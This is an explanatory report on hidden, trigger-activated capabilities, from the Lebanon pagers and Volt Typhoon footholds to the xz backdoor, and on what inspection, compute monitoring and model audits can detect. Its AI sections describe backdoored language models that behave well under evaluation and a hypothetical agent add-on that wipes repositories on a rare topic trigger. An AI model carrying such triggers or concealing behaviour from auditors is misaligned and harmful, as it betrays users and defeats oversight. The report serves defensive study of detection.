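# Hidden capabilities that wait for activation, and what AI monitoring can and cannot detect

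## What is a dormant capability, and what does monitoring look for?

In early June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at four Russian airbases with about 117 drones. Its security service had hidden the drones under retractable wooden roofs on trucks and driven them close to their targets. According to a policy brief on the attack (Fiott, 2025), the preparations took 18 months, and the drones stayed dormant until operators in Ukraine activated them remotely.

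Each truck carried a dormant capability, a harmful function that is already in place but stays inactive until something switches it on. The description also fits the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024, software that waits for a certain date, and an AI model that works properly for every customer except its saboteur's target. Customs officers, arms inspectors, network defenders and AI auditors all look for dormant capabilities, though they don't always use the same words for them.

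*Prepositioning* means putting a capability or an access route in place before a conflict, for use later. The US government's CI Fortify web page, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), lists both malware and access points among the things Chinese hackers have put into American infrastructure. Such an access point is a *foothold*, meaning covert access to a computer network, and it may contain no destructive code. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon kept footholds in some networks for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A *trigger* is the signal, date, place or input that activates a dormant capability.

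The word *backdoor* means different things in different fields. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. Machine-learning researchers usually mean a behaviour. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI, gives the example of an image classifier whose training an attacker has corrupted, so that adding a square of white pixels to a picture produces whatever label the attacker wants. Both meanings fit a broader definition of a backdoor as a hidden function that a trigger activates, whether in software, a chip or an AI model. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password has a foothold in the system without needing a backdoor.

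Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the AI version as a conditional rule. Let T be a yes-or-no test on everything that reaches the system: the current input, the documents and tools around it, its memory, and the settings of the software that runs it. The system takes action a with probability M(a) if T = 1 and B(a) if T = 0, where M is the malicious policy and B is the benign one. The attacker wants M to work reliably, B to look like an honest product, and T almost never to equal 1 by accident. NIST also says a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. A tester who tries ordinary inputs will therefore see B almost every time.

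### Hiding places and triggers

A physical object is the simplest place to hide something. Besides trucks, Fiott mentions shipping containers and buildings. Fiott adds that an attacker can buy and arm drones inside the target country, so border checks would not catch them.

In a computer network, the dormant capability may be a foothold or a planted program. SLEEPWALKER, a Windows implant that the researcher Dominik Reichel found, can sit idle for weeks. Its makers disguised it as an agent of the security company ESET, and it contains no malicious code, according to TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it*. The Hacker News' *New SLEEPWALKER Backdoor Waits for One Crafted Packet* (2026) describes how it waits for one specially crafted network packet and then runs instructions in its own bytecode. This suggests that anyone who examines the idle file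 would find the code for running instructions but not the instructions themselves.

Chips can carry functions that a designer left in for testing. MITRE's *CWE-912*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, describes a device with undocumented "special access features" that the designer meant only for failure analysis. Someone who works out the right commands can use these features to read and rewrite the device's memory.

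An AI model's dormant capabilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models that were helpful under evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour when they received a cue, such as the current year in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the cue looks ordinary.

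An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools, files and a memory, can also carry a dormant capability outside the model's weights. Matsuoka lists stored memories, start-up instructions, plug-ins and configuration files among the possible hiding places. In one invented scenario, a company runs the same coding agent on laptops and cloud servers, and a popular add-on contains a rule to delete every repository and backup within reach when a certain combination of topics appears. The agents work normally for months, until somebody mentions those topics together in a routine email. Replacing the model would not help, because the rule is in the add-on. Matsuoka found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of an attack that included all these steps, although researchers have demonstrated the parts separately.

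The type of trigger does not depend on where the capability is hidden. Ukraine's operators sent a signal, and SLEEPWALKER also needs one. A signal must travel through a channel, which the defender can also watch or cut. A trigger based on a date needs no channel, and one based on a place may not either. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested some agents with a backdoor that fired when the user's recorded location was Reykjavik. Other agents' backdoors were triggered by a block of network addresses, a language, or a formal writing style. The experiments changed only the trigger and kept the rest of the prompt harmless.

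Inputs are the widest class of trigger. Matsuoka's list includes fixed phrases, combinations of two or three subject terms, web page or email content, a particular tool's name, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Combinations are hard to test for because 10,000 ordinary terms form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, any of which could be the trigger.

Matsuoka stresses that the implant and the trigger are separate, and finding one does not reveal the other. A trigger may have no effect on a clean system. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports the reverse case in a test of a search method on a model with a known backdoor. The model repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt starts with a certain deployment marker. The method put a cluster of deployment-like phrases at the top of its list, but none of them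 activated the backdoor. An auditor with that list would have good reason to suspect a backdoor without having seen any harm.

### Secret functions and documented ones

MITRE defines hidden functionality as functions that are undocumented, outside the specification, and not accessible in any way that is obvious to users or administrators. The definition doesn't require malice, so it includes joke features and built-in maintenance accounts. In one of MITRE's real cases, a wireless access point's manual listed a web interface as the only means of configuration, but an undisclosed remote-login service also ran by default. An inspector can at least look for secret functions of this kind by comparing the device with its documentation and treating anything extra as a finding.

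The method fails for a function that the papers describe. For example, many products have a remote update channel that lets the manufacturer replace their software. Buyers know about the channel and want it because it delivers security fixes. Whoever controls it could also use it to install a harmful function. An inspector who examines the product today would correctly report that it contains no such function, because nobody has written it yet. Whether to call this a dormant capability is partly a matter of taste. Only the access route is in place, so it is more useful to find out who controls that route, which cannot be determined by scanning the product.

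Attackers do exploit ordinary functions in this way. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) analyses a campaign against industrial controllers reachable from the internet. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group needed no custom malware and probably connected with the standard software that engineers use, so its traffic could resemble authorised work. To prepare, it spent 18 months building and rotating rented servers. But these were not the utilities' machines, and searching the controllers for secret functions beforehand would have missed the danger.

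### What each kind of monitoring measures

Inspectors examine objects and code. For cargo, Fiott recommends X-ray and backscatter scanners, trained dogs, and sensors that detect a battery's magnetic field or residual heat even when a drone is inactive. Inspecting software means reading the code or running it. To check for hidden functions, MITRE suggests running live tests, noting which parts of the code the tests never reached, and then reading those parts closely.

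Compute monitoring measures how many chips there are, where they are and how heavily they are used. It is feasible because AI training uses a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a cluster of only 16 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households. An electricity meter may therefore reveal an undeclared training site, but it can't show whether a model trained there has a backdoor.

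Model evaluation measures the model itself. A behavioural test examines only the model's outputs, while a white-box audit examines its weights and internal activity. Neither automatically covers an agent's memory and add-ons, so Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify how it will behave inside other software.

### Completeness and correctness

Arms control offers a useful distinction between correctness, meaning that what a party declared is used as stated, and completeness, meaning that the party declared everything relevant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has to verify both under its comprehensive safeguards agreements (IAEA, 2013). An inspector who counts the fuel at a declared reactor is checking correctness, and the count can match the declaration even if an undeclared plant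 is running elsewhere. The agency began a programme to strengthen its completeness checks in 1993, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states (IAEA, 2022).

For chips, Parshall takes completeness to mean that the inspectors know of every chip that could train a model, and correctness to mean that the owners of the known chips use them as declared. The idea can be stretched to functions. A secret function is a failure of completeness because the documentation omits it, while a manufacturer who sends sabotage through an update channel fails on correctness by breaking a declaration about use. Completeness is usually harder to check because inspectors have to find what is missing from the list they were given.

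### A good scanner and a rare target

Suppose a million consignments pass through a port and ten of them carry a hidden function. The port's scanner catches 95% of such consignments and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is its false-alarm rate. If the port scans everything, the scanner will flag nine or ten consignments that carry the hidden function and about 10,000 that don't, so any given alarm has roughly a one in a thousand chance of being real. Opening all the flagged consignments, at an hour each, would take one person about five years.

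Scanning a random 5% cuts the work, with the following results.

| | Scan everything | Scan 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Consignments scanned | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Real finds, on average | 9.5 | about 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one real find | almost 100% | 39% |
| Chance that at least one hidden function gets through | 40% | almost 100% |

The share of alarms that are real is still about one in a thousand, but the scan is now less likely to find any of the ten hidden functions. Each has a 5% chance of being scanned and a 95% chance of being detected if it is, which gives a 4.75% chance of detection overall. The chance that all ten go undetected is 0.9525 to the tenth power, or about 61%. Even the full scan has a 40% chance of missing at least one.

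These figures assume, generously, that the scanner's misses are independent. If one workshop built all ten devices to a single design that the scanner cannot detect, the scanner will miss all ten, and the 95% measured on other devices will not apply.

Sampling works much better when the hider needs many hiding places and the inspector needs to find only one. Parshall considers a covert training run of 10^26 operations, split among about 130 small sites hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95% chance of exposing at least one site within two years, provided that inspectors always detect a covert site when they visit one. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of exposing one would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

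So finding nothing can be weak or strong evidence, depending on how much was scanned and how many hidden functions there might be. Suppose the port authority initially thinks it equally likely that the stream contains ten devices with hidden functions or none. It scans 5% of the stream, and every alarm turns out to be false. That result had a 61% chance of occurring if the ten were there and was certain if they weren't, so the authority should lower its estimate that they are there from 50% to 38%. If the possibilities were one such device or none, the estimate should fall only from 50% to 49%. A full scan that also found nothing would lower the single-device estimate to about 5%.

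The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible. Its most favourable conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities, rests on having found no indications of diversion or of undeclared material and activities. How much that conclusion tells us depends on how likely the search was to find such indications if there were any to find. In the port example, that probability was given. For a backdoor in an AI model, where the unknown trigger is one of billions of possible ones, auditors have to estimate the probability from backdoors that researchers planted, which may not resemble a real attacker's.

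## Which dormant capabilities have been found, and what exposed them?

Researchers plant backdoors to test their detectors, but people have also hidden capabilities from real opponents or customers. Eight such cases are documented well enough to compare, four in physical goods and four in computer networks or software.

### Pagers and drones

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded almost simultaneously across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Hezbollah, the Lebanese party and armed movement, had issued them to its members. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including at least two children, and wounded about 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

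The explosive was inside the pagers' battery packs, and a message sent to the pagers set it off. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners when they arrived in February, without triggering an alarm. Users noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, but that has many innocent explanations. The group was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

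The radios had been in Lebanon much longer. According to The Washington Post, Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began getting them to Hezbollah in 2015 and used them only to eavesdrop for nine years. Anyone who caught a radio transmitting during those years would have had good evidence of spying and might well not have checked for anything else.

US officials told Axios that Israel detonated the pagers when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover that they were rigged. If they are right, an inspector who comes close to finding a hidden weapon can prompt its owner to use it, and a detection rate doesn't measure that risk.

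In Ukraine's strike on Russian airbases in June 2025, the truck drivers who moved the weapons apparently didn't know what they were carrying, so questioning them would have revealed little. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how Ukraine's security service reportedly recruited the Russian drivers to haul wooden cabins to fuel stations and lay-bys near the bases and park there at set times. Operators then opened the cabin roofs remotely and used Russia's own mobile phone networks to fly the drones out. Ukraine had smuggled in about 150 drones and launched 117 of them, and the trucks blew up afterwards.

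Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) gives Ukraine's own count of 41 aircraft damaged or destroyed. Fiott cites reports that 12 bombers were beyond repair. The 18 months usually quoted for the operation cover its planning and preparation. A roadside check could have found the drones only while the loaded trucks were on the road, which may have been a small part of that time.

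The signal passed through Russian networks, so Russia could in principle have blocked it. But those networks also carried everyone else's calls and data, and Russia did not know there was a signal to block. After the strike, according to Chatham House, unverified videos showed Russian authorities checking long lines of trucks.

Fiott cites reports that, before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Mossad operatives had put drones and missiles close to Iranian military sites after months of preparation. Israel used them to disable air defences, which let its jets enter Iranian airspace and bomb radars and command posts. Less is public than in the Ukrainian case about exactly where the weapons were and how their operators activated them. In both cases, the attack itself exposed the weapons.

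### Trains that would not start

The Polish case involves a commercial dispute. In 2022, several Impuls trains built by Newag would not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them for a regional railway in Lower Silesia. SPS could find no mechanical fault, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for winning hacking competitions. They extracted the software from the trains' computers and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't.

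In December 2023 the three researchers reported that the software contained several conditions for disabling a train. One was standing still for about ten days, which happens during a major overhaul but hardly ever in normal service. Another was staying at the coordinates of particular repair workshops. Some versions reacted to a replaced component or to a date. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of controls in the driver's cab that unlocked the train.

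Newag denies putting any such locks into its trains. It has called the accusation slander by competitors and suggested that someone else tampered with the software. It also sued SPS and the researchers. In a December 2024 update, the three researchers described lawsuits of 140 pages accusing them of copyright infringement and unfair competition, and six official investigations into the affair, two of them criminal. The courts had not ruled on the claims by then.

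Whoever wrote the locks, they were discovered because they stopped trains at a workshop that was losing money on each stopped train, had similar trains for comparison, and could pay for experts. If a lock had stopped one train a year somewhere else, people would probably have mistaken it for an ordinary breakdown.

### Volt Typhoon's footholds

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group which has had long-term access to American infrastructure, leaves very little for a scanner to find. According to CISA, the hackers usually study an organisation and its staff, then get in through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall. They look for an administrator's password, use it to copy the database of user accounts, and crack the other passwords on their own machines. They can then log in as employees and use the administration tools already on the network, a practice known as living off the land.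 In some networks they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

At that stage the foothold is mostly a list of valid passwords. Passwords change, so the group has to come back for new ones, and each return gives the defender another chance to notice. At one victim, the group probably copied the account database from three servers over four years.

A victim may still learn of an intrusion from someone else. According to The Record, a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, learned of its intrusion just before Thanksgiving in 2023, when the FBI phoned its assistant general manager. The hackers had been inside for about 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. The utility was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial networks, and sped up the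 work after the discovery.

Two announcements in 2026 are easy to confuse but concern different operations. On 26 August, the US government seized internet domains belonging to a Chinese group called QTFY. On 28 October, *Silent Train* (2026), from the security research team Black Lotus Labs at the American telecoms company Lumen, described a covert network that Volt Typhoon has used since 2023.

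QTFY mainly supplies hacking tools. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces it to a Nanjing company, founded in 2018, that has business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The company built QScan, which searches the internet for weak points and processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. Another of its products, QTRouter, sends hackers' traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial relays so that it blends in with ordinary users' traffic. *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, calls the group a quartermaster because several Chinese hacking groups have used its equipment.

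QTFY's tools relied on fixed domain names, so a court order was enough to cut them off, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). Silent Train has nothing comparable to seize because it consists of short chains of hijacked routers and other devices. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the hackers use each chain once, against a single target, and then discard it. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said they could build a new one in under two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). QTFY had several customers, so Volt Typhoon could have been one of them, but that would not make the two systems one operation.

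Silent Train is only loosely a rebuilt network, because Volt Typhoon had evidently begun work on it before losing the KV botnet, the hijacked routers it had been using until then. Lumen first saw regular activity on Silent Train in November 2023, shortly before the FBI disrupted the KV botnet, and the group used the new network more heavily afterwards. Removing the relays also did not by itself invalidate passwords already stolen from victims.

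Traffic seen from outside the victims' networks exposed Silent Train. Lumen notified hundreds of organisations over three years, and the investigations that followed uncovered at least four campaigns using previously unreported flaws. The targets were often central management systems, from which one login can reach a whole company or its customers. The intruders kept some of their tools only in memory and in several cases erased or altered the logs (Zorz, 2026, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*), so a victim who examined the machine a week later could easily have found nothing.

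Claims about how long such groups go undetected need some care. Somebody had noticed QTFY within about two years of its founding, although stopping it took much longer. According to *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), the FBI was investigating by 2019. The FBI's timeline also includes a complaint that a sensitive American facility sent to the group's email address in November of that year. Yet the article's subheading describes QTFY's customers as entering networks undetected for more than eight years.

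### Spying or sabotage?

A foothold is hard to classify because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage. An administrator's password that opens a folder of engineering drawings may also open the controls of a pump. A spy studying a power company has to map its network and find its control systems, and so does a saboteur. Their actions differ only once the saboteur changes a setting or cuts the power.

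In 2024 the US agencies behind the CISA advisory concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. They cited its choice of targets, which did not look like ordinary espionage, and its behavior. After stealing passwords, the hackers did little except explore and return to renew their access, and private researchers reported that they did not take data. They also tried the manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment. In one confirmed case they had moved into a control system and could have reached another.

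The argument based on the absence of data theft has weakened. Horka told Zetter that Lumen had seen the group taking documents about military operations and network structures, and he thinks it is combining espionage with prepositioning. The hackers also stole information about industrial systems at the Littleton utility, which would be useful to either a spy or a saboteur. Because the group deletes logs, investigators who find no sign of stolen data cannot be sure that none was taken.

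The targets' locations are weak evidence of the attackers' purpose. Lumen found the targets concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas, and linked this to the military bases, communications and logistics there that would matter in an Indo-Pacific conflict. California and Texas are the two most populous states, so they would probably have many victims anyway. Hawaii has a small population, so its place on the list is stronger evidence of preparation for a conflict, but a spy interested in the US Navy would target it too.

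The better evidence for sabotage is the group's interest in control systems and in small water and power companies, whose secrets are worth little to a foreign government. But some of these companies serve military bases or larger firms and could be a way into them, so this evidence is not conclusive. The group seems to have been acquiring the ability to disrupt. Evidence from the networks can't show whether anyone in Beijing has decided to use that ability, or under what conditions.

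China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports that tied Volt Typhoon to a criminal ransomware gang and accused the United States of inventing a Chinese threat. According to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, Chinese officials made similar claims in meetings until a summit in Geneva in December 2024, when they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

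That acknowledgement is weaker than the headlines about it. The account comes from unnamed US officials, who described the remarks to The Wall Street Journal as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to SecurityWeek. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* notes that the Chinese officials did not directly state that China was responsible. The Americans present still took the comments as confirmation and as a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

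The public case that Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state relies largely on statements by the agencies that investigated it. American agencies issued the 2024 advisory with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but it describes what the hackers did more fully than how anyone traced them to Beijing. The FBI has published more on QTFY. It names the company and its business partners, and it reports that distinctive browser identifiers from addresses in China indicate that Chinese government personnel in several places used QTRouter. That evidence does not show who Volt Typhoon works for. An outsider can reasonably accept the attribution because so many agencies and companies have tracked the group, though much of the proof is secret.

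### Hidden code in xz Utils, Gauss and SLEEPWALKER

The remaining cases involve actual programs, which analysts could take apart. xz Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, became a maintainer, and released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. On some systems, the remote-login program loads the xz library, which let the attacker use the backdoor to run commands without a password.

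The trigger was a connection carrying instructions signed with a secret cryptographic key. Testing with guessed inputs would not have set it off, because such a key is practically impossible to guess. Reading the project's public source code would not have been enough either, because most of the malicious code was disguised as test data and the step that turned it into a working program was only in the packaged release.

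Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the xz backdoor by accident. While measuring the speed of something else, he noticed that remote logins used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. He also remembered some odd error messages from earlier tests. He traced both to xz and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. By then it had reached test versions and some fast-updating versions of Linux, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

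The backdoor slowed down every login, including those that didn't activate it, so Freund could detect it without finding the trigger. He could also trace the delay into the code because the program was open source, which customers of closed products usually can't do. The backdoor's makers had already released a second version to try to remove the error messages. If they had also removed the delay, the backdoor might have gone into the next round of stable releases.

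Gauss, an older case, is an espionage program that is still partly unexplained. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it in June 2012 while looking for malware related to Flame, which had been discovered a few weeks earlier. Gauss had been active since about September 2011. Kaspersky counted about 2,500 infected computers, most of them in Lebanon, and found that the program stole passwords, including those for Lebanese banks.

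One component, which spread on USB sticks, carried an encrypted payload. The program computes the decryption key from folder names on the computer it has reached, so the payload opens only on a machine with the right configuration. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without finding the key, and in August 2012 it published the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help. No one appears to have published a decryption since. Analysts know where the payload is and roughly how its trigger works, but not what it does or whom it was meant for.

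SLEEPWALKER, the Windows implant that Dominik Reichel described in August 2026, poses a similar problem because any harmful commands would arrive only after activation. Reichel decrypted its settings and found only an order to keep listening for the trigger, according to The Hacker News. The implant makes no outgoing connections of its own and contains no internet addresses, so software that looks for contact with known hostile servers would not flag it.

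Reichel had one copy of the file and no information about where it came from. He could not identify a victim or an author, or tell whether anyone had ever used it. An intruder would have needed administrator rights on the computer before installing it. So if SLEEPWALKER was in use somewhere, an earlier break-in there had gone unnoticed.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | Hiding place | Trigger | Time undetected | What exposed it |
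|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagers in Lebanon | Battery packs | Message to the pagers | About 7 months | The explosions |
| Ukrainian drones in Russia | Wooden cabins on trucks | Remote command over mobile networks | Unknown part of 18 months | The attack |
| Israeli drones and missiles in Iran | Near military sites; details unclear | Not public | Unknown; preparation took months | The attack |
| Newag trains | Control software | Long standstill, location, replaced part or date | Unknown; trains were failing in 2022 | Breakdowns, then hired experts |
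| Volt Typhoon | Stolen accounts in victims' networks | None built in; a person logs in | At least 5 years in some networks | Government and private investigators |
| xz Utils | Compression library | Connection signed with a secret key | 5 weeks | An engineer investigating slow logins |
| Gauss payload | Component that spreads on USB sticks | A particular computer's configuration | About 9 months | Experts hunting for related malware |
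| SLEEPWALKER | File posing as part of Windows | One crafted network packet | Unknown | A researcher analysing a single file |

Routine inspection found none of the eight capabilities. Three were discovered only when their owners used them. The Newag locks were also discovered after they activated, but outside experts had to show that the breakdowns were deliberate. Specialists from outside the affected organisations found Gauss and SLEEPWALKER, and such specialists or government agencies found many of the Volt Typhoon footholds. Freund found the xz Utils backdoor by chance, although a less skilled person would probably have ignored the half-second delay that led him to it.

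When a hidden capability came to light before any attack, the clue was usually something else that it did or needed. The xz backdoor used processor time. Volt Typhoon needed relays, and a telecoms company could see their traffic. Gauss resembled a program that analysts already knew. Nobody found a hidden function by trying inputs until one activated it. Defenders can look for traces like these without knowing the trigger, but this helps little against something like a parked truck, which gave off no signal that anyone was looking for.

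The discoveries also had different results. Freund's led to the removal of the backdoor within days. Kaspersky found the Gauss payload, but its purpose remained unknown. Defenders who remove Volt Typhoon from one network still have to worry about the group getting in with another stolen password.

### The cases that are missing

The table overrepresents dormant capabilities that their owners used in spectacular attacks, because those attacks exposed them. It leaves out capabilities that are still waiting undetected and those that their owners quietly removed before anyone found them. Horka warned that Lumen's observations "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", because the chains disappear so quickly.

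Another bias makes routine inspection look worse than it is. A customs officer who finds explosives in a crate, or a company that rejects a suspicious software update, may never make the news. The eight cases are famous partly because ordinary checks failed. We therefore can't use "none out of eight" to estimate how often inspection succeeds, and we also can't conclude that only eight cases existed.

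The times in the table are also biased. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers plant 100 footholds on the same day. Defenders have a 50% chance per year of finding each of 50 clumsy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 50 careful ones. After four years, they would have found about 47 clumsy footholds and 9 careful ones. Someone who studied only those 56 would conclude that most intruders are clumsy and get caught quickly, but about 41 of the 44 footholds still in place would be careful ones.

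Uren notes that one of China's relay networks, the KV botnet, had been running for almost two years when the US government disrupted it, and another, Raptor Train, for more than four. QTFY had been working for the Chinese government since at least 2018. Uren suggests that the KV botnet was found unusually fast. These are only the known networks, and any that have stayed hidden since 2018 would raise the average running time.

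## What can inspecting a device, its chips or its code establish?

Hezbollah scanned its pagers, but the scanners raised no alarm. With more time and money, an inspector could have taken some of the pagers apart, photographed their chips under a microscope or read their software. Closer inspection reveals more about each device but takes longer, so the inspector can check fewer of them.

### Shipping containers

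In 2007 the US Congress tried to have every incoming sea container inspected from the outside. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's copy of the act, a container loaded at a foreign port may not enter the United States unless it has been scanned abroad with both an imaging machine and a radiation detector. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* sets a deadline of 1 July 2012, but lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone it by two years at a time.

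By 2016 the department had postponed the scanning requirement three times, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. Customs officers checked all of the about 12 million containers arriving at American ports each year for radiation, but took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only the roughly 5% they considered high-risk. They took most of these images after the containers arrived. FreightWaves' *CSI's evolution* puts the share inspected overseas in about 2013 at a fraction of 1%, so very few containers were getting the check that the law describes.

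Cost was one reason. CBO estimated that scanning and imaging everything at the 453 foreign ports involved would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years, compared with $1.3 billion for imaging 5% by the existing method. The ports were also in 130 countries, any of which could refuse or demand the same checks on American exports. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, postponed the deadline in May 2014, according to Naylor Network. In his letter, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive", according to The Loadstar's *US port capacity*.

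Imaging every container on arrival would add only $4 billion to $8 billion over the ten years. CBO worries that, under this option, a nuclear weapon could explode in an American port before anyone had imaged it. That risk matters less for a drone or a rigged radio that will wait months for a signal, so the port of arrival would be a good place to look for those.

Officers open a container if its image looks dangerous or doesn't match the list of declared contents. Drones hidden in wooden cabins, like those Ukraine used, might fail that check, but a shipment of routers with altered software would pass because the container would hold the routers on the list.

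American customs officers still use intelligence and shipping records to choose which containers to examine. They should do better than a random 5% sample if the dangerous shipment looks unusual on paper. A saboteur who ships through an established company with a clean record might face less than a 5% chance of having the container imaged. In *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach works.

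### A bus inside a mountain

In 2025 Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, examined two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the testers wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the supplier could access a bus's controls.

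The cameras had no internet connection, but the Yutong bus had a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card. The manufacturer could use this connection for software updates and diagnostics. It reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter's own account is more cautious. Ruter found an ordinary update channel that happened to reach something important, but its account mentions no hidden function, no sign that Yutong had ever misused its access, and no trial in which the testers stopped a bus remotely.

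Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Ruter examined the bus itself, which is a reason to trust its finding about what the connection reaches. Yutong's promise about approval is harder to check, because if it is only company policy, examining a bus cannot confirm that Yutong will keep to it.

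The test also can't show whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. Ruter compared a new Chinese bus with an old VDL bus, so the difference may come from age, and a new VDL bus might have a similar connection. But testing one bus is enough to establish that the channel exists in that model, because the channel is part of the design.

Ruter focused on controlling the bus's connection to the outside rather than searching for harmful code that might arrive through it. Bus-News notes that the bus has only one such connection, and removing the SIM card cuts it. Ruter also began setting up a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. These defences also work against outsiders. Experts had found flaws in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong. The provider has since fixed them, but an intruder might have exploited them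 without Yutong's knowledge. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate.

### Chips under a microscope

A sabotaged chip can do harm without a connection to its maker, because the harmful function can be part of the circuit. Many companies send their chip designs to another company's factory, where somebody could make a small change before production. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an inspector could find such a change afterwards.

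The researchers used four chips whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, a finished chip is hard to rewire, so one researcher made ten small changes to the design files for each chip. The others had to find where the chip and the files differed, without knowing what to look for or where.

Researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the photographs with the design file and cropped out the image of each standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that usually performs one logical operation. It then compared each image with a reference picture of the cell type specified in the file. Where the file specified empty filler, the software looked for signs of a working circuit.

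| Chip | Cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. They also had 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, a rate of about 0.015%. Only about one in 15 of the 554 alarms was real, so someone would have to check each location by eye, which is tedious but possible. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so a cleaner laboratory would reduce the number.

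The method destroys the chip, and the areas photographed were only one or two square millimetres each. The processor in an Nvidia H100 covers about 814 square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the H100 processor, whose features are much smaller. Microscopes built for this purpose should be faster, but inspecting every chip in a data centre this way is impractical.

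Destroying a chip to inspect it is less of a drawback if the saboteur changed the production files, because every chip made from those files would have the same change and carefully inspecting one could reveal it. If somebody instead swapped a few chips during shipping, a small sample would probably contain only genuine ones.

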